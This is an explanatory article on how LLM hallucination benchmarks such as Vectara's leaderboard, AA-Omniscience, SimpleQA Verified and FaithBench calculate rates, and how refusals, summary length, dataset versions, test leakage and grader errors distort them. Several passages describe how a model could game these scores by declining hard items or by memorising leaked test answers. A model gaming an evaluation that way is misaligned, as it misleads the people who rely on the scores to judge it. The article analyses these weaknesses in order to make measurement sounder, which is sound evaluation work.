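The formula that Vectara uses, flagged summaries divided by summaries produced, resembles the error rate among attempts. Refusals affect only the separate answer rate.

For the two old OpenAI models, the same kind of formula would give 76% for o4-mini, which answered 99% of the questions, and 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which answered 48%. Quoting only the 54% would leave out that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half of the questions.

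A model can lower its expected hallucination rate by declining hard articles, but not by declining articles at random. For example, a model might hallucinate in 2 of 50 easy summaries and 20 of 50 hard ones, a rate of 22%. If it declines half of the hard articles and does no better on the rest, its rate falls to 16% (12 of 75 summaries), even though it is less useful and no more accurate.

Vectara's top-25 chart requires a 95% minimum answer rate, which limits how much a model can lower its published rate by refusing. The limit is looser than it seems because the best models have so few flagged summaries. A model that would fail on 8 articles out of 100 could refuse 5 of those 8 and still qualify, with 3 flagged summaries out of 95. Its published rate would be 3.2%, about the same as the leader's 3.3% at launch. No real model could identify its own failures so precisely, so the actual effect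 must be smaller. A cautious reader can count refusals as failures, which restores the 8% in this example. That is also a reasonable measure for anyone whose work stops when the model refuses.

### Claims, answers and whole summaries

The formulas above count answers or summaries, but a summary usually makes several claims. If a model writes summaries of 10 claims each, and every claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, then about 9.6% of its summaries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^10). A benchmark that counts claims would report an error rate of 1% for this model, while one that counts summaries would report 9.6%.

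The same calculation works in reverse. If Gemini 3 Pro's summaries had 10 independent claims each, its 13.6% rate on Vectara's leaderboard would mean that about 1.5% of its claims were wrong. Under the same assumption, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% rate would mean that about 0.3% were wrong. These figures are only illustrations, since the number of claims varies between summaries.

Errors are also probably not independent, because a model that misunderstands an article is likely to make several mistakes about it. Suppose 100 summaries contain 10 claims each, and 10 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. Then 10% of the summaries contain an error if each error is in a different summary, but only 1% do if all the errors are in the same one. Converting between per-claim and per-summary rates therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed across summaries, which can't be worked out from a single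 published percentage.

Summary length matters for the same reason. At a 1% error rate per claim, 4.9% of summaries with 5 claims would contain an error, compared with 18.2% of summaries with 20 claims. A model that writes short summaries can therefore get a much lower hallucination rate than one that is equally accurate per claim but includes more information. Vectara's prompt sets a maximum length but no minimum. The company publishes each model's average summary length, which it calls "sometimes helpful for additional context". This understates its importance, since two models' rates are hard to compare if one writes twice as much as the other. Length may also explain part of Vectara's finding that rates are generally higher for longer articles, if models write longer summaries of them.

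In SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, each answer is normally a single fact, so counting answers is nearly the same as counting claims. At the other extreme, some tests treat a whole piece of professional work as one unit. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, one material hallucination reduces the score for an entire task to zero. If a document makes 200 independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 87%. Not every error would be material, but a model could do badly on such a test with an error rate per claim that would be excellent on a test of single facts.

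The right unit depends on who will check the work. An editor who verifies every sentence can plan around the error rate per claim. For a manager who forwards summaries unread, the number of summaries with at least one error matters more.

### The argument that accuracy rewards guessing

OpenAI published the SimpleQA figures to support an argument about how scoring affects the way developers train models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the full argument. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

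Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucination has two stages. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Models learn spelling well because it follows regular patterns, but a person's birthday doesn't follow from any pattern. If the training text rarely mentions it, the model has no good way to distinguish the true date from a plausible false one. Kalai and colleagues treat this as a classification problem, in which a model that cannot separate valid statements from invalid ones will generate some false ones. OpenAI describes asking a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday and getting three different dates, all wrong.

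The second stage explains why later training does not remove these errors. A model that doesn't know a birthday and guesses "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If the test counts only correct answers, guessing has a slightly higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero. These gains add up over thousands of questions, so developers who want to rank high on a leaderboard have a reason to train models that guess.

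In the SimpleQA example, gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 2 points lower than o4-mini on accuracy and abstained on 52 of every 100 questions. If it had guessed on those 52 and got 2 right, it would have matched o4-mini's accuracy. It would also have given 50 more wrong answers, which would not affect the accuracy score. The example favors OpenAI's newer model, but the arithmetic is correct.

OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, and giving partial credit for expressing uncertainty where appropriate. It acknowledges that some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, but adds that the main benchmarks need to change because new hallucination tests will have little effect while hundreds of ordinary benchmarks still reward guessing.

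Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the instructions how confident the model should be before answering and how many points it loses for a wrong answer. The penalty determines the confidence threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than abstaining earns only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A threshold of 50% therefore requires a deduction of 1 point for a wrong answer, a threshold of 75% requires 3 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 9.

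AA-Omniscience's net score deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so it rewards answering whenever a model is more than 50% sure. The test's instruction is to abstain rather than be wrong. A model that is 60% sure could reasonably take that as a reason not to answer, but it would gain 0.2 points on average by answering. Stating the 50% threshold in the instruction would remove this ambiguity. The idea of a penalty came from earlier work by Wei and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues cite.

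### Objections to penalising errors

The arithmetic shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not how much this reward shapes the models people use. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In its own example, the company resisted the incentive by releasing a model that abstained on half the questions and scored slightly lower on accuracy as a result.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks penalise abstention, but it also points to training on human feedback as a reason models sound confident. People rate answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that raters prefer, which is often fluent and confident. If this is a large part of the problem, changing how benchmarks score answers would not fix that part.

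No penalty size is neutral, either. For the two OpenAI models the size hardly matters, because deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. It matters more for the current leaders on AA-Omniscience. Fable 5.1, with about 68 right and 22 wrong, beats Gemini 4 Carbon, with about 59 right and 5 wrong, if the penalty is less than roughly half a point, and Carbon wins if it is larger. Someone looking for ideas to check later might choose a small penalty, and a pharmacist would want a large one. Any single ranking applies the same penalty for all readers, and a ranking by plain accuracy sets it at zero.

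A penalty can also make an unhelpful model look good. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have a net score of 0, enough to place it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. They say this is rare in practice, since the lowest attempt rate among those models was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. The top scores have since risen to around 50, so a model that always abstained would no longer come close to the leaders. Partial credit for abstaining would make the problem worse. If each abstention earned a quarter of a point and errors carried no penalty, a model that always abstained would score 25 on SimpleQA and narrowly beat o4-mini.

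For some kinds of work, discouraging attempts would be a mistake. In announcing AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues said that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other contexts, such as writing new features for a program. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work, so a failed attempt does little harm. OpenAI's call to change the main benchmarks therefore applies less well to the many that test coding or mathematics, where the user can often check the result easily.

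People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model could learn to follow thresholds in tests but still guess when the prompt contains none. Testing the same questions with and without a stated threshold would show whether this had happened.

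## Checking the dataset version and its coverage

Two hallucination rates can measure the same property with the same formula, under the same benchmark name, and still come from different questions. Publishers remove items that have become too easy, correct faulty ones and add new subjects, often without changing the benchmark's name. Before comparing two scores, a reader needs to know which set of items produced each one and whether each test used the whole set.

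A version number doesn't always show how much a benchmark changed. Artificial Analysis halved the number of questions in v1.1 of AA-Omniscience, but in v1.1 of AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, it changed only how it calculates the ratings, and the ranking stayed largely the same. Vectara just called its new leaderboard the "next generation" of the old one. The number of items is often a better clue. A Vectara rate from 1,000 articles or an AA-Omniscience rate from 6,000 questions comes from a version that has since been replaced.

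### Vectara's new articles

Vectara's old dataset had 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and Daily Mail news articles. By 12 August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed 25 models with hallucination rates below 2%. GPT-5 at high effort hallucinated in 1.4% of its summaries, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 1.9%. The documents had become too easy to show clear differences between the models, and Vectara gave the clustering of top scores as a reason for replacing them.

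The replacement dataset, launched in November 2025, has 7,731 articles, of which 3,792 are simple and 3,939 are complex. Five of the models Vectara discussed at the launch also appear in the August table.

| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort) | Over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
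| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (May 2025 release) | Over 10% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate rose at least sevenfold from the old articles to the new ones, and gpt-oss-120B's rose at least fourfold, while Flash-Lite's hardly changed. Both OpenAI models had lower rates than Flash-Lite on the old articles but have much higher rates on the new ones. The original DeepSeek R1 had ten times GPT-5's rate on the old set. That ratio is impossible on the new set, where GPT-5's rate is above 10%, because R1's would have to exceed 100%. Vectara's announcement does not specify which release of R1 it tested. If it was the May release, R1's rate must have risen, but if it was the original, the rate could have fallen.

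Copies of the August table remain online, so readers can still find the claim that GPT-5 hallucinates 1.4% of the time. At launch, no model in Vectara's chart of the new results had a rate below 3.3%. So a lower rate attributed to Vectara for a model from 2025 or earlier was probably measured on the old articles.

Ranks can't be compared across versions either. Vectara left out models it believed were no longer in broad use, so a model could move up the list just because others were removed.

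### Why the causes are hard to separate

Vectara changed the articles and the prompt together, and may also have used different versions of its detector for the two boards. The model settings are uncertain too, because the announcement of the new board lists the model only as "GPT-5". On the old articles, GPT-5's hallucination rate was 1.4% at high effort and 4.9% at minimal effort. If Vectara used minimal effort for the new board, the rise could be as small as twofold.

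The prompt is the least likely cause. The old prompt included instructions to stick to the passage and summarize its core information concisely. The new one adds the ban on inference and outside knowledge and the fixed sentence for declining. Models that follow these instructions should hallucinate less, so the new prompt is unlikely to have caused a large rise. It could still have done so indirectly. For example, a model told to maintain the tone of a technical manual may try to reproduce more of the manual's detail.

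Longer summaries could account for some of the rise. GPT-5's summaries of the old articles averaged 96 words. If its errors were independent and equally common per word on both sets, its summaries would have to be about 720 words, seven and a half times as long, for its hallucination rate to pass 10%. The new prompt limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length, so the article would need at least 3,600 words. Some articles are that long, but length alone could explain the rise only if such articles were typical.

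The remaining possible causes are the detector and the difficulty of the articles. Greater difficulty is the more natural explanation, and the one Vectara gives, but Flash-Lite's result complicates it. A small, cheap model would normally struggle more with a technical manual than GPT-5 would. Flash-Lite may copy the source's wording more closely while GPT-5 rephrases and connects ideas, which would lead GPT-5 to make more errors on dense text. A detector that treats rephrasing as hallucination would produce the same pattern.

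Vectara could separate these causes by running a few models on both sets of articles with both prompts and grading all the summaries with one detector. The announcement reports results only for the new articles with the new prompt.

### What the splits add

Vectara also breaks down the new results by article complexity, length (ten bands) and subject (ten categories, from sport to law). The prompt and the detector stay the same within each breakdown, so they can't have caused the higher hallucination rates on complex articles. The breakdowns are better evidence than the comparison between the old and new leaderboards that the choice of articles affects scores.

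The breakdowns don't fully separate complexity from length. If the complex articles also tend to be longer, each breakdown will partly reflect the other factor. A table of rates for short simple, long simple, short complex and long complex articles would show how much each factor contributes.

A model's rate on the simple half can be roughly compared with its rate on the old leaderboard, since Vectara's example of a simple article comes from a news site and most of the old documents were news. If the model's rate on the simple half is nearly the same as its old rate, the complex articles probably caused most of its overall rise. If its rate on the simple half is also several times higher, something else must explain the rise, perhaps length or the detector.

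Readers can also use the split to adjust a rate to their own work. Suppose a model hallucinates on 6% of simple articles and 14% of complex ones. Its overall rate is 10.1% on Vectara's almost even mix. The same model's expected rate is 6.8% for a newsroom where 90% of the articles are simple, and 13.2% for an engineering firm where 90% are complex. An overall rate depends on the benchmark's mix of simple and complex articles, and few organisations will have the same mix.

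### Removing easy questions from AA-Omniscience

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published with version 1, revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. It warns that the new scores are "not directly comparable with v1".

It gives the number removed only for the published questions, but the minimum for the others can be calculated from the totals. Removing 600 published questions from 6,000 leaves 5,400, so Artificial Analysis must have removed at least 2,400 others to reach 3,000. It also had to remove one more old question for each new one it added.

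A hypothetical example shows how much dropping questions could change a model's score. A model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly and 1,200 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 1,200. The testers then drop 2,400 of the questions it answered correctly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6,000 | 3,600 |
| Correct | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Wrong | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Abstained | 1,200 | 1,200 |
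| Accuracy | 60% | 33% |
| Net score | 40 | 0 |
| Error rate among attempts | 25% | 50% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

The model's accuracy nearly halves and its net score falls by 40 points, even though the model and its answers to the remaining questions are unchanged. The hallucination rate stays the same because its formula doesn't include correct answers. Accuracy has a weight of 10% in the Intelligence Index, so the 27-point drop would also lower the model's score there by about 2.7 points.

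Dropping these questions also widens the gaps between models. Suppose a second model had a net score of 34 on the original 6,000 questions and also answered all 2,400 of the dropped ones correctly. Its score falls to −10, which puts it 10 points behind the first model instead of 6. This is the benefit of removing saturated questions, which add the same amount to every score because every model answers them correctly. But a reader who saw only the new scores might think the second model had fallen further behind.

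Dropping questions that every model answered correctly does not change the models' ranking. If the ranking changes, the cause must be something else, such as the new questions, the corrections, or dropped easy questions that some models had missed.

#### The measured change for Claude Fable 5.1

Artificial Analysis plots each model's net score on both versions. Scores generally fell, but Claude Fable 5.1's rose from about 43 to 46. Its accuracy was 67.2% on version 1 and is 68% on version 1.1. Its hallucination rate went from 72.6% to about 69%, but rounding in the new scores could account for that difference.

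Removing easy questions can't explain these results. Fable 5.1 failed to answer about 1,970 of the 6,000 questions correctly on version 1, but only about 960 of 3,000 on version 1.1. Dropping questions it had answered correctly would not change the number of failures, and adding new questions could only increase it. If the 600 published questions were typical of the set, they probably accounted for about 200 of the failures. Removing those 600, and then only easy questions until 3,000 remained, would have left about 1,770 failures and an accuracy of 41%.

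Something must therefore have happened to roughly 800 other questions that Fable 5.1 had failed. Artificial Analysis may have dropped or corrected them, or the model may have answered them correctly on a retest. A new grader is not the reason, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to the current one on 6 August, before the model's release.

Corrections could explain the change in scores. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer loses the point. This happens most often to the most accurate models, so correcting the questions would help them most. That would fit the results, since the model with the highest accuracy on the leaderboard gained while most models lost ground. But 800 is a lot of faulty questions, and one model is weak evidence. If Artificial Analysis published how many questions it had removed, corrected and added, readers could tell how much of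 version 1's apparent hallucination came from faults in the test.

The mix of subjects may have changed too. Version 1.1 still covers 42 topics, but some fields probably had more saturated questions and so lost more of their questions. A model that is strong in law and weak in medicine could score higher or lower just because the proportions of the two shifted.

A score needs a date as well as a version number, because the questions may change within a single version. Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience so that they could keep updating its questions with recent data. This keeps the test relevant but makes old scores harder to interpret. On version 1, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy is 54% in an early article and 56% on the later leaderboard. Revised questions could explain that difference, as could a different grader or effort setting.

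### Repairing a question set: SimpleQA Verified and HalluHard

Google DeepMind researchers made SimpleQA Verified by cutting down OpenAI's SimpleQA. They dealt with wrong reference answers, removed duplicates and balanced the topics. Each change can affect a model's score for a different reason.

Wrong reference answers limit the highest score a model can get. If 5% of the answers in a set are wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 95%. A model that knows 70% of the facts will score about 66.5%, and one that knows 30% will score about 28.5%. Correcting the answers raises the stronger model's score by about 3.5 points and the weaker one's by about 1.5, which widens the gap between them from about 38 points to 40.

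Duplicates give some facts more weight than others. If a set asks for the same footballer's birthplace in four different wordings, a model that has it wrong will probably get all four questions wrong. Removing three of them will raise that model's score and lower the score of a model that knew the answer. Changing the balance of topics can also move a score in either direction, depending on what the model knows.

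The net effect is hard to predict without running the same model on both sets. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the original SimpleQA correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. Most of that 48-point gap surely comes from the models, but part of it may come from the questions, and it's impossible to tell how much from these two scores alone.

HalluHard also has an updated question set. Each question begins a conversation, so changing one can alter every answer that follows. A reported HalluHard rate therefore needs the question set's version or date, even if only a few questions changed.

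### Leaked test questions

Questions can also become less reliable without anyone changing them. Once a benchmark's questions and answers are public, other websites may copy them, and developers who collect text from the web may include them in training data. The model can then recall the answer to a test question without knowing much else about the subject, which makes it look more knowledgeable than it is. This problem is called leakage or contamination.

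The effect could be substantial even if only part of a test leaks. Version 1 of AA-Omniscience had 600 published questions out of 6,000. If a model that would normally answer half of those 600 correctly and half wrongly had memorised all the answers, its accuracy would rise by 5 points and its net score by 10. If it would normally have abstained on some of them, memorising the answers could also raise its hallucination rate, as genuine learning can.

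Leakage of the source documents gives a model little advantage in a test of faithfulness, because the model receives them anyway. The greater risk is that a developer trains a model on summaries that score well on the test. Vectara's old set allowed this, because the company published the articles, the models' summaries and an open version of its detector. The new articles are private, which makes it harder for other companies to train on them but doesn't restrict Vectara, whose own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, was fifth on the old leaderboard with a hallucination rate of 0.9%.

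#### What the comparison of public and private questions shows

For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis published some of the questions and kept the rest private. At launch, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the two groups. The correlation was 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

This is good evidence that the public and private questions are about equally difficult. Researchers who can use only the public questions will therefore get nearly the same ranking as Artificial Analysis does with the private ones. Models also didn't score higher on the public questions, as they would have if the published answers had leaked widely.

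However, the questions had little opportunity to leak. Artificial Analysis had removed version 1's published questions, so the new public ones should have been unavailable until the launch in October 2026, when developers had already trained the 86 models. The comparison is therefore better understood as a baseline. If models trained in 2027 score several points higher on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage will be the likely explanation.

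An average over 86 models can also hide leakage in one of them. If a single model scored 10 points higher on the public questions because it had memorised them, the mean difference would move by only 0.12 points, and the correlation would barely change. A reader needs a particular model's own two scores to look for leakage in it.

The comparison also cannot rule out leakage of the private questions. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions there. It does not send the reference answers, but a developer that kept the questions could work out the answers. There is no evidence that any developer has done this. If one had, its model could score equally well on both groups of questions, and the comparison would not reveal the leak.

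A more revealing test would use version 1, whose 600 public questions had been available for almost a year. Artificial Analysis could compare models trained before and after the questions were published, and check whether only the later models did better on the public questions than on the private ones.

SimpleQA Verified has no private half, so nobody can make this comparison. Leakage could explain some of Gemini 3 Pro's gain of almost 18 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro also had 56% accuracy on version 1 of AA-Omniscience, well above the other seven models compared earlier. Because nine in ten of those questions were private, this result suggests that much of its knowledge is real.

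If a model gives a wrong reference answer from the original SimpleQA, and that answer is hard to find anywhere else, the model has probably seen the test. A researcher would first have to rule out a common source, such as an old Wikipedia error that misled both the question writer and the model.

### Models that take only part of the test

Two models' scores on the same dataset version may still cover different items. This can badly distort comparisons on a benchmark that averages several tests, such as FACTS. Its four parts differ greatly in difficulty, so a model's average depends on which parts are included.

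Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the parts range from 30.6% to 73.2%. The table shows how its average would change if some parts were missing.

| Parts included | Average for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All four | 51.3% |
| All except parametric | 58.2% |
| Grounding and search | 67.7% |
| Search only | 73.2% |

GPT-5 averages 61.8% over all four parts, and Gemini 3 Pro averages 68.8%. If Claude Opus 4.5's average covered only grounding and search, it would appear to beat GPT-5's four-part average, although GPT-5 did better on every part. Claude's score on search alone is higher than Gemini 3 Pro's four-part average as well.

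A model that can't process images would benefit in the same way if the leaderboard averaged its other scores. Leaving out the image part raises the averages of these three models by 4 to 8 points. Counting the missing part as zero would understate the model's performance for anyone who wants it only for text. The fairest comparison uses only the parts that both models were tested on, which a reader can easily calculate if the leaderboard shows the separate scores.

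HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, 272 of which include an image. Artificial Analysis gives models that can't process images only the text of those 272 questions and grades them on all 1,000. This keeps the questions the same for every model, but the scores of text-only models then reflect their inability to process images as well as gaps in their knowledge.

Refusals create a similar problem in summarisation. Vectara reports that only 831 of the 1,000 documents on its old leaderboard got a summary from every model, mostly because certain words triggered content filters. It calculated each model's rate from those 831, so every model was scored on the same documents, but this excluded the 169 that at least one model had refused. On the new leaderboard, each model's rate covers only the articles that model summarised, so two models with answer rates of 95% may have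 skipped different articles.

The figure of 831 may have been out of date by August 2025. That month's table gives GPT-4o a rate of 1.5%, but 12 flagged summaries out of 831 would round to 1.4% and 13 would round to 1.6%. The rates of 0.9% for Mockingbird-2-Echo and 2.1% for Grok 3 are also impossible with 831 summaries. Vectara was probably already using a different set of documents for at least some models and had not updated its description.

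## Checking the grader that labelled the answers

Two graders can produce very different hallucination rates from the same responses. People cannot label thousands of responses from every new model, so most leaderboards use software, which also makes mistakes.

### Detectors and language-model judges

Vectara's HHEM is a trained detector that returns a score between 0 and 1 without an explanation. The free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters and runs on an ordinary computer. In Vectara's published examples, it returns 0.01 for the source "The capital of France is Berlin" and the output "The capital of France is Paris". That low score is right for a test of faithfulness, because the output contradicts the source. For "I am in California" followed by "I am in United States", it returns 0.65, which is not far above the 0.5 cut-off even though the first statement clearly supports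 the second.

The cut-off also discards information. According to *HHEM v2*, Vectara calibrated version 2.0 so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the output is consistent with the source. If 100 summaries all scored 0.6 on such a scale, the published hallucination rate would be 0%, although about 40 of them should contain a hallucination.

A language model can grade a short answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which doesn't require knowledge of the subject. Most of these judgements are easy, and the difficult ones involve rounding, incomplete answers and hedging.

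A language model can also do HHEM's job of deciding whether a source supports a summary. That is harder because the model has to check every statement against the whole source. It is also slower. In Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, a GPT-4-based method took up to 35 seconds on a text that HHEM processed in 0.6 seconds.

### How HHEM's versions affect the rate

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real hallucinations that a grader flags. Specificity is the share of faithful summaries that it passes. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Researchers often average sensitivity and specificity to get balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50%.

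Vectara released HHEM-1.0 in November 2023. Its input was limited to 512 tokens until version 2.0 removed the limit in April 2024. Version 2.1 and a new ranking followed later that year. The current leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, which is available only through Vectara's platform, so outsiders can no longer download the grader and check its labels.

Vectara illustrates the improvement with a summary of a passage about the film *Boyhood*. The summary named the film's director and writer, but the passage mentions neither. HHEM-1.0 gave the summary 0.98, a confident pass, and HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26.

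Results on RAGTruth, a set of responses that people checked for hallucinations, show how much the version can matter. Vectara's figures imply that people found hallucinations in about 23% of the RAGTruth summaries. The last column of this table is calculated from that share and the other two columns.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Precision | Hallucination rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 9.3% | 51.4% | 4% |
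| HHEM-2.0 | 10.8% | 81.5% | 3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 31.9% | 75.6% | 10% |
| GPT-4, as Vectara tested it | 27.0% | 82.1% | 7% |
| GPT-4, as RAGTruth's creators tested it | 82.2% | 46.9% | 40% |

The same models would have a hallucination rate from 3% to 40%, depending on the grader. All three versions of HHEM understate the rate because they miss most of the hallucinations. HHEM-2.0 is a better detector than HHEM-1.0, but it gives a lower rate because it raises fewer false alarms.

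The two GPT-4 results are the most worrying. Vectara reports using the same prompt template as RAGTruth but getting nearly the reverse balance of precision and sensitivity. It suspects that OpenAI updated the model between the two tests. That is only a hypothesis, but a benchmark that identifies its grader only as "GPT-4" clearly doesn't give enough detail.

HHEM-2.3 would come much closer to the human figure. In Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, its sensitivity on RAGTruth summaries was at least 75.8% at every article length, while HHEM-2.1-Open never exceeded 37.7%. If 23% of the summaries contained hallucinations, HHEM-2.3 would correctly flag at least 17% of all the summaries. However, Vectara was comparing its paid product with its free one, and it keeps most details of its training data confidential. It did train HHEM-2.1-Open partly on RAGTruth. If it also trained HHEM-2.3 on that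 data, the test would overstate how well the detector does on unfamiliar text. The gap was smaller on another dataset, TofuEval. On its shorter media transcripts, balanced accuracy was 78.5% for HHEM-2.3 and 71.6% for HHEM-2.1-Open. On the longer ones, HHEM-2.1-Open fell to 62.6%, while HHEM-2.3 stayed at about 78%.

The effect on Vectara's leaderboard is harder to measure. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* reports that Intel's small Neural-Chat 7B model ranked first under HHEM-1.0, with a hallucination rate of 2.8%, just ahead of GPT-4 at 3%. When Vectara introduced HHEM-2.1, OpenAI's models led, followed by Orca-2 and then Neural-Chat. The new detector probably caused some of that change, but Vectara may also have added new models.

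The detector could also explain part of the jump in rates between Vectara's old and new articles. In August 2025, Vectara was still using HHEM-2.1 for the old leaderboard. If HHEM-2.1 caught about a third of real hallucinations, as it did on RAGTruth, a detector that caught all of them would only have tripled GPT-5's rate, from 1.4% to a little over 4%. The rest of the rise, to more than 10%, would need another cause, such as harder articles or more false alarms.

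### Testing graders on hard cases

To find difficult cases, *FaithBench* ran five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and two OpenAI models, on ten models' summaries of each article. It kept an article only if the detectors disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries. It then discarded articles with problems such as stray advertisements or picture captions, which left 660 summaries of 66 articles.

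Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the summaries, with at least two working on each batch. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 when the comparison covered only consistent summaries and unwanted hallucinations, and lower when it included borderline categories such as "benign". They reached this agreement only after discussing their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. A detector that matched the final labels perfectly would therefore do better than many experts do alone.

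None of the detectors did much better than guessing, which would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 57.7%, followed by GPT-4o at 56.3%, HHEM-2.1 at 55.7% and HHEM-2.1-Open at 51.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than guessing, at 44.9%.

HHEM's labels could still be much better than random on ordinary summaries, because these results come from summaries chosen for disagreement between detectors. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on it is 60% or 40%. Choosing such summaries therefore guarantees a low average score for the detectors used to select them. A detector that labels 52% of hard summaries and 97% of the rest correctly would be right 92.5% of the time overall if one summary in ten were hard.

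Selection does not fully explain these results, because the three MiniCheck detectors were not used to choose the summaries and still none exceeded about 55%. When the leading models hallucinate in only one or two summaries per hundred, obvious errors are rare, so the ranking may depend largely on cases that detectors find difficult, even if those cases are few.

### Giving the judge labelled examples

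FaithJudge, a grader from researchers at Vectara and several universities, uses a language model as a judge to check summaries for hallucinations. It gives the judge the source article and other models' summaries of it, in which people have marked each hallucination, linked it to the relevant part of the source and labelled its severity. If several models have already confused the same two people in an article, these examples can help the judge detect that mistake in a new summary.

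*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested this on a larger version of the FaithBench data, with 750 summaries of 75 articles. For each summary, the judge received the labels for the other nine summaries of the same article. OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort reached a balanced accuracy of 84% as the judge, compared with 68.8% for the best method without examples. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones.

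The 84% excludes borderline summaries, which were much harder for the judge. It flagged 34 of the 84 benign cases and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. With more examples in the prompt, it caught more hallucinations but also raised slightly more false alarms. A majority vote among several models did no better than o3-mini alone.

The researchers also ranked the ten models by the number of summaries with hallucinations of any kind. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge's ranking put 6 in the opposite order from the human ranking, and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order.

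That comparison favours FaithJudge because FaithJudge graded the same summaries that people had labelled, while HHEM's ranking came from Vectara's wider set of articles. The gap also depends on the date, since Vectara's ranking of the same ten models in the 2024 version of *FaithBench* has only six inversions by the same count. So FaithJudge's advantage is well supported for labelling individual summaries but less certain for ranking models.

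Hallucination rates are also much higher on FaithJudge's leaderboard than on Vectara's old one. GPT-4o had a rate of 15.9% on FaithJudge's leaderboard and 1.5% on Vectara's in August 2025. The grader is only one reason, because FaithJudge's leaderboard also uses the hard FaithBench articles and adds question answering and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. For the added tasks, the researchers removed every source on which no earlier model had hallucinated.

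FaithJudge needs people to label several summaries of each article before it can grade a new one. That is practical for 75 articles but would be expensive for the 7,731 on Vectara's new leaderboard. The labelled summaries also come from older models, so they will help less if newer models make different mistakes.

### Errors in the human labels

Wrong human labels lower a good grader's measured accuracy, just as wrong reference answers lower a good model's score. The FaithJudge paper reports some incorrect labels in the FaithBench data, so a few of the judge's apparent mistakes may be annotator errors.

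Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* with a new benchmark, TRIVIA+. It tests detectors on answers based on retrieved documents, some of them longer than any in earlier benchmarks of this kind. After careful human annotation, the researchers made three more sets of labels with deliberate errors. The chance of a wrong label varied by item, as it would if annotators made more mistakes on confusing texts.

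Chen and colleagues found that label noise made detectors worse, and that even the best detectors could still improve considerably. A basic language-model judge was competitive with more elaborate methods, which weakens Vectara's case for specialised detectors on accuracy, though not on speed or cost. Label noise also makes reported accuracies harder to interpret, since a developer may have trained a detector on faulty labels and then tested it on other faulty labels.

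### Correcting a rate for grader errors

If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are known, it is easy to calculate the rate it will report. Let p be the true share of responses that contain a hallucination. The grader flags some of these correctly and also flags some of the remaining 1 − p by mistake:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If a grader has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a model hallucinates in 2% of its summaries, then out of 1,000 summaries the grader would flag 16 of the 20 that contain a hallucination and 49 of the 980 faithful ones. The observed rate would be 6.5%, and about three-quarters of the flags would be false. For a model with a true rate of 5%, the observed rate would be 8.75%. The second model hallucinates two and a half times as often as the first, but its observed rate is only about a third higher.

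This grader would report a 5% hallucination rate even for a model that never hallucinated. It overstates true rates below 20% and understates those above. For example, FaithJudge understated the rate on the clear FaithBench cases, flagging 58% of the summaries when people found hallucinations in 66%.

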